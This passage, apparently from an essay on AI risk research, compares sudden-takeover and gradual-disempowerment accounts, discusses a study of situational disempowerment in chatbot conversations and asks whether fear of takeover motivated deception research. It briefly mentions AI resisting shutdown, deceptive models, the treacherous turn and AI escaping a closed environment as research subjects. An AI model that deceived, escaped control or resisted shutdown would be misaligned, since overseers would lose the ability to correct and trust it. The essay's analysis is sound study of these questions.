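*Who's in Charge?* measures situational disempowerment, which, as its authors point out, differs from the loss of influence in the 2025 paper. Someone can understand the world correctly and act on their own values while having no influence over the economy or the state. For example, a clerk laid off from the insurance company would not be situationally disempowered if she knew exactly what had happened to her and strongly objected to it.

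Conversely, millions of people could take bad romantic advice from a chatbot while human voters, managers and officials remained fully in charge. Losing a skill doesn't count as disempowerment by the study's definition unless the skill helps people see clearly or act on their values. The study's example is people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. For a society, though, losing the ability to run its own power grid could matter a great deal even if everybody was satisfied with the replacement.

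The rate of moderate or severe potential also varied by subject. It was highest, at about 8 per cent, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and below 1 per cent in those about software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use. If people are handing important economic work to AI, they are more likely to be doing it in the software conversations, where this measure detects few problems.

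Sharma and his colleagues suggest how the two problems could meet. Before AI competes with people directly, teams of people and AI will probably compete with people working alone. If the teams win because they are more efficient, but their members no longer make their own value judgements, more and more important work could reflect values that nobody really holds. The study does not test this, which would require following organisations over several years and comparing their decisions with what the people in them wanted.

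### What policy papers did with the two accounts

Policy writers in 2026 could draw on both accounts but found sudden loss of control easier to work with. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, leaves passive loss of control out of its chapter on loss of control. Incident management, the topic of *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, suits events that people can detect and respond to, such as an AI escaping from a closed environment. In a gradual handover like the insurance company's, it would be hard to say on which day the company should have reported an incident.

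*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* discusses gradual disempowerment and calls for a formal definition of it. This makes sense, because arms control negotiators can't verify compliance with a rule against something they haven't defined. The gradual account had reached policy debates by 2026, though in this case mainly as a problem for further research.

### Did the accounts cause the research?

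Kulveit and colleagues say that takeover and misuse scenarios "have motivated most of the work on AI existential risk", both technical and political. They are well placed to know, but they offer the claim as background to their own argument and do not support it with a count of research projects. Kasirzadeh had made a similar complaint a year earlier, and both were arguing that their own subject deserved more attention.

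The explanation is convincing for the early work. Nobody in 2010 had a machine that might resist being switched off, and no company needed its machines to be corrigible. It is hard to see why anyone would have worked on the problem without first imagining something like Bostrom's or Yudkowsky's AI. The researchers' training also affected their approach. Decision theory is well suited to studying one rational machine, but it is much less help in explaining why a government stops listening to its citizens.

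The sudden-takeover account explains less about the later experiments. People had described the treacherous turn years before anyone tested a language model for deception, so the arrival of suitable models, rather than belief in the treacherous turn, can explain why the tests began when they did. Deception is also easier to study by experiment than a gradual handover of control, because a researcher can rerun a model with one sentence of its instructions changed but can't rerun decades of economic history with fewer computers. Some of this work would also have attracted companies that had no fear of a takeover, because customers don't want software that deceives them.

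The survey gives another reason to doubt that belief was decisive, because researchers gave the superintelligence scenario about the same median probability as its rivals, yet it received far more attention. This evidence is weaker than it looks. Someone could reasonably work on the less likely of two disasters if she had a better chance of preventing it. Research that began when the sudden account was dominant might also continue for years because people had built their careers on it.

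*Who's in Charge?* needed both motivation and means. Half of its authors had helped write the main paper on gradual disempowerment, so they had a reason to want the study. The other half worked for a company that had the conversations it studied and a tool for analysing them privately. Even with both, the group measured situational disempowerment because it was practical to investigate, and left the larger loss of influence for later.

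Many projects are relevant to both accounts. Tools for inspecting a model might reveal a deceptive model like Hubinger's Pascal, but they could also provide some of the transparency that Critch wanted for the public. The number of interpretability papers would therefore be weak evidence of which danger researchers feared.

Funding records would help more, especially if they included rejected applications. They could be used to test Kulveit's claim that funding in AI safety developed around other threats. If funders received good proposals on gradual disempowerment and turned them down, their beliefs were probably holding the subject back. If hardly any proposals arrived, researchers may not have known what to propose. Both patterns would result in few funded projects, so total spending is not enough to tell which one occurred.

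Researchers could also follow people who changed their minds. If most of the 69 per cent who had become less worried about a single superintelligence carried on with the same projects, training and opportunity probably influenced their choice of work more than belief did. Another test would be to compare economists and computer scientists who hold the same views about AI. If the economists study wages and the computer scientists study deception, their professions explain more of the difference than their views do.

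A government could require large companies to report which decisions they had delegated to AI and how often people overruled it. This would test more clearly whether researchers had avoided the gradual account for lack of data. If few of them used the reports, the shortage of data was probably never the main obstacle.
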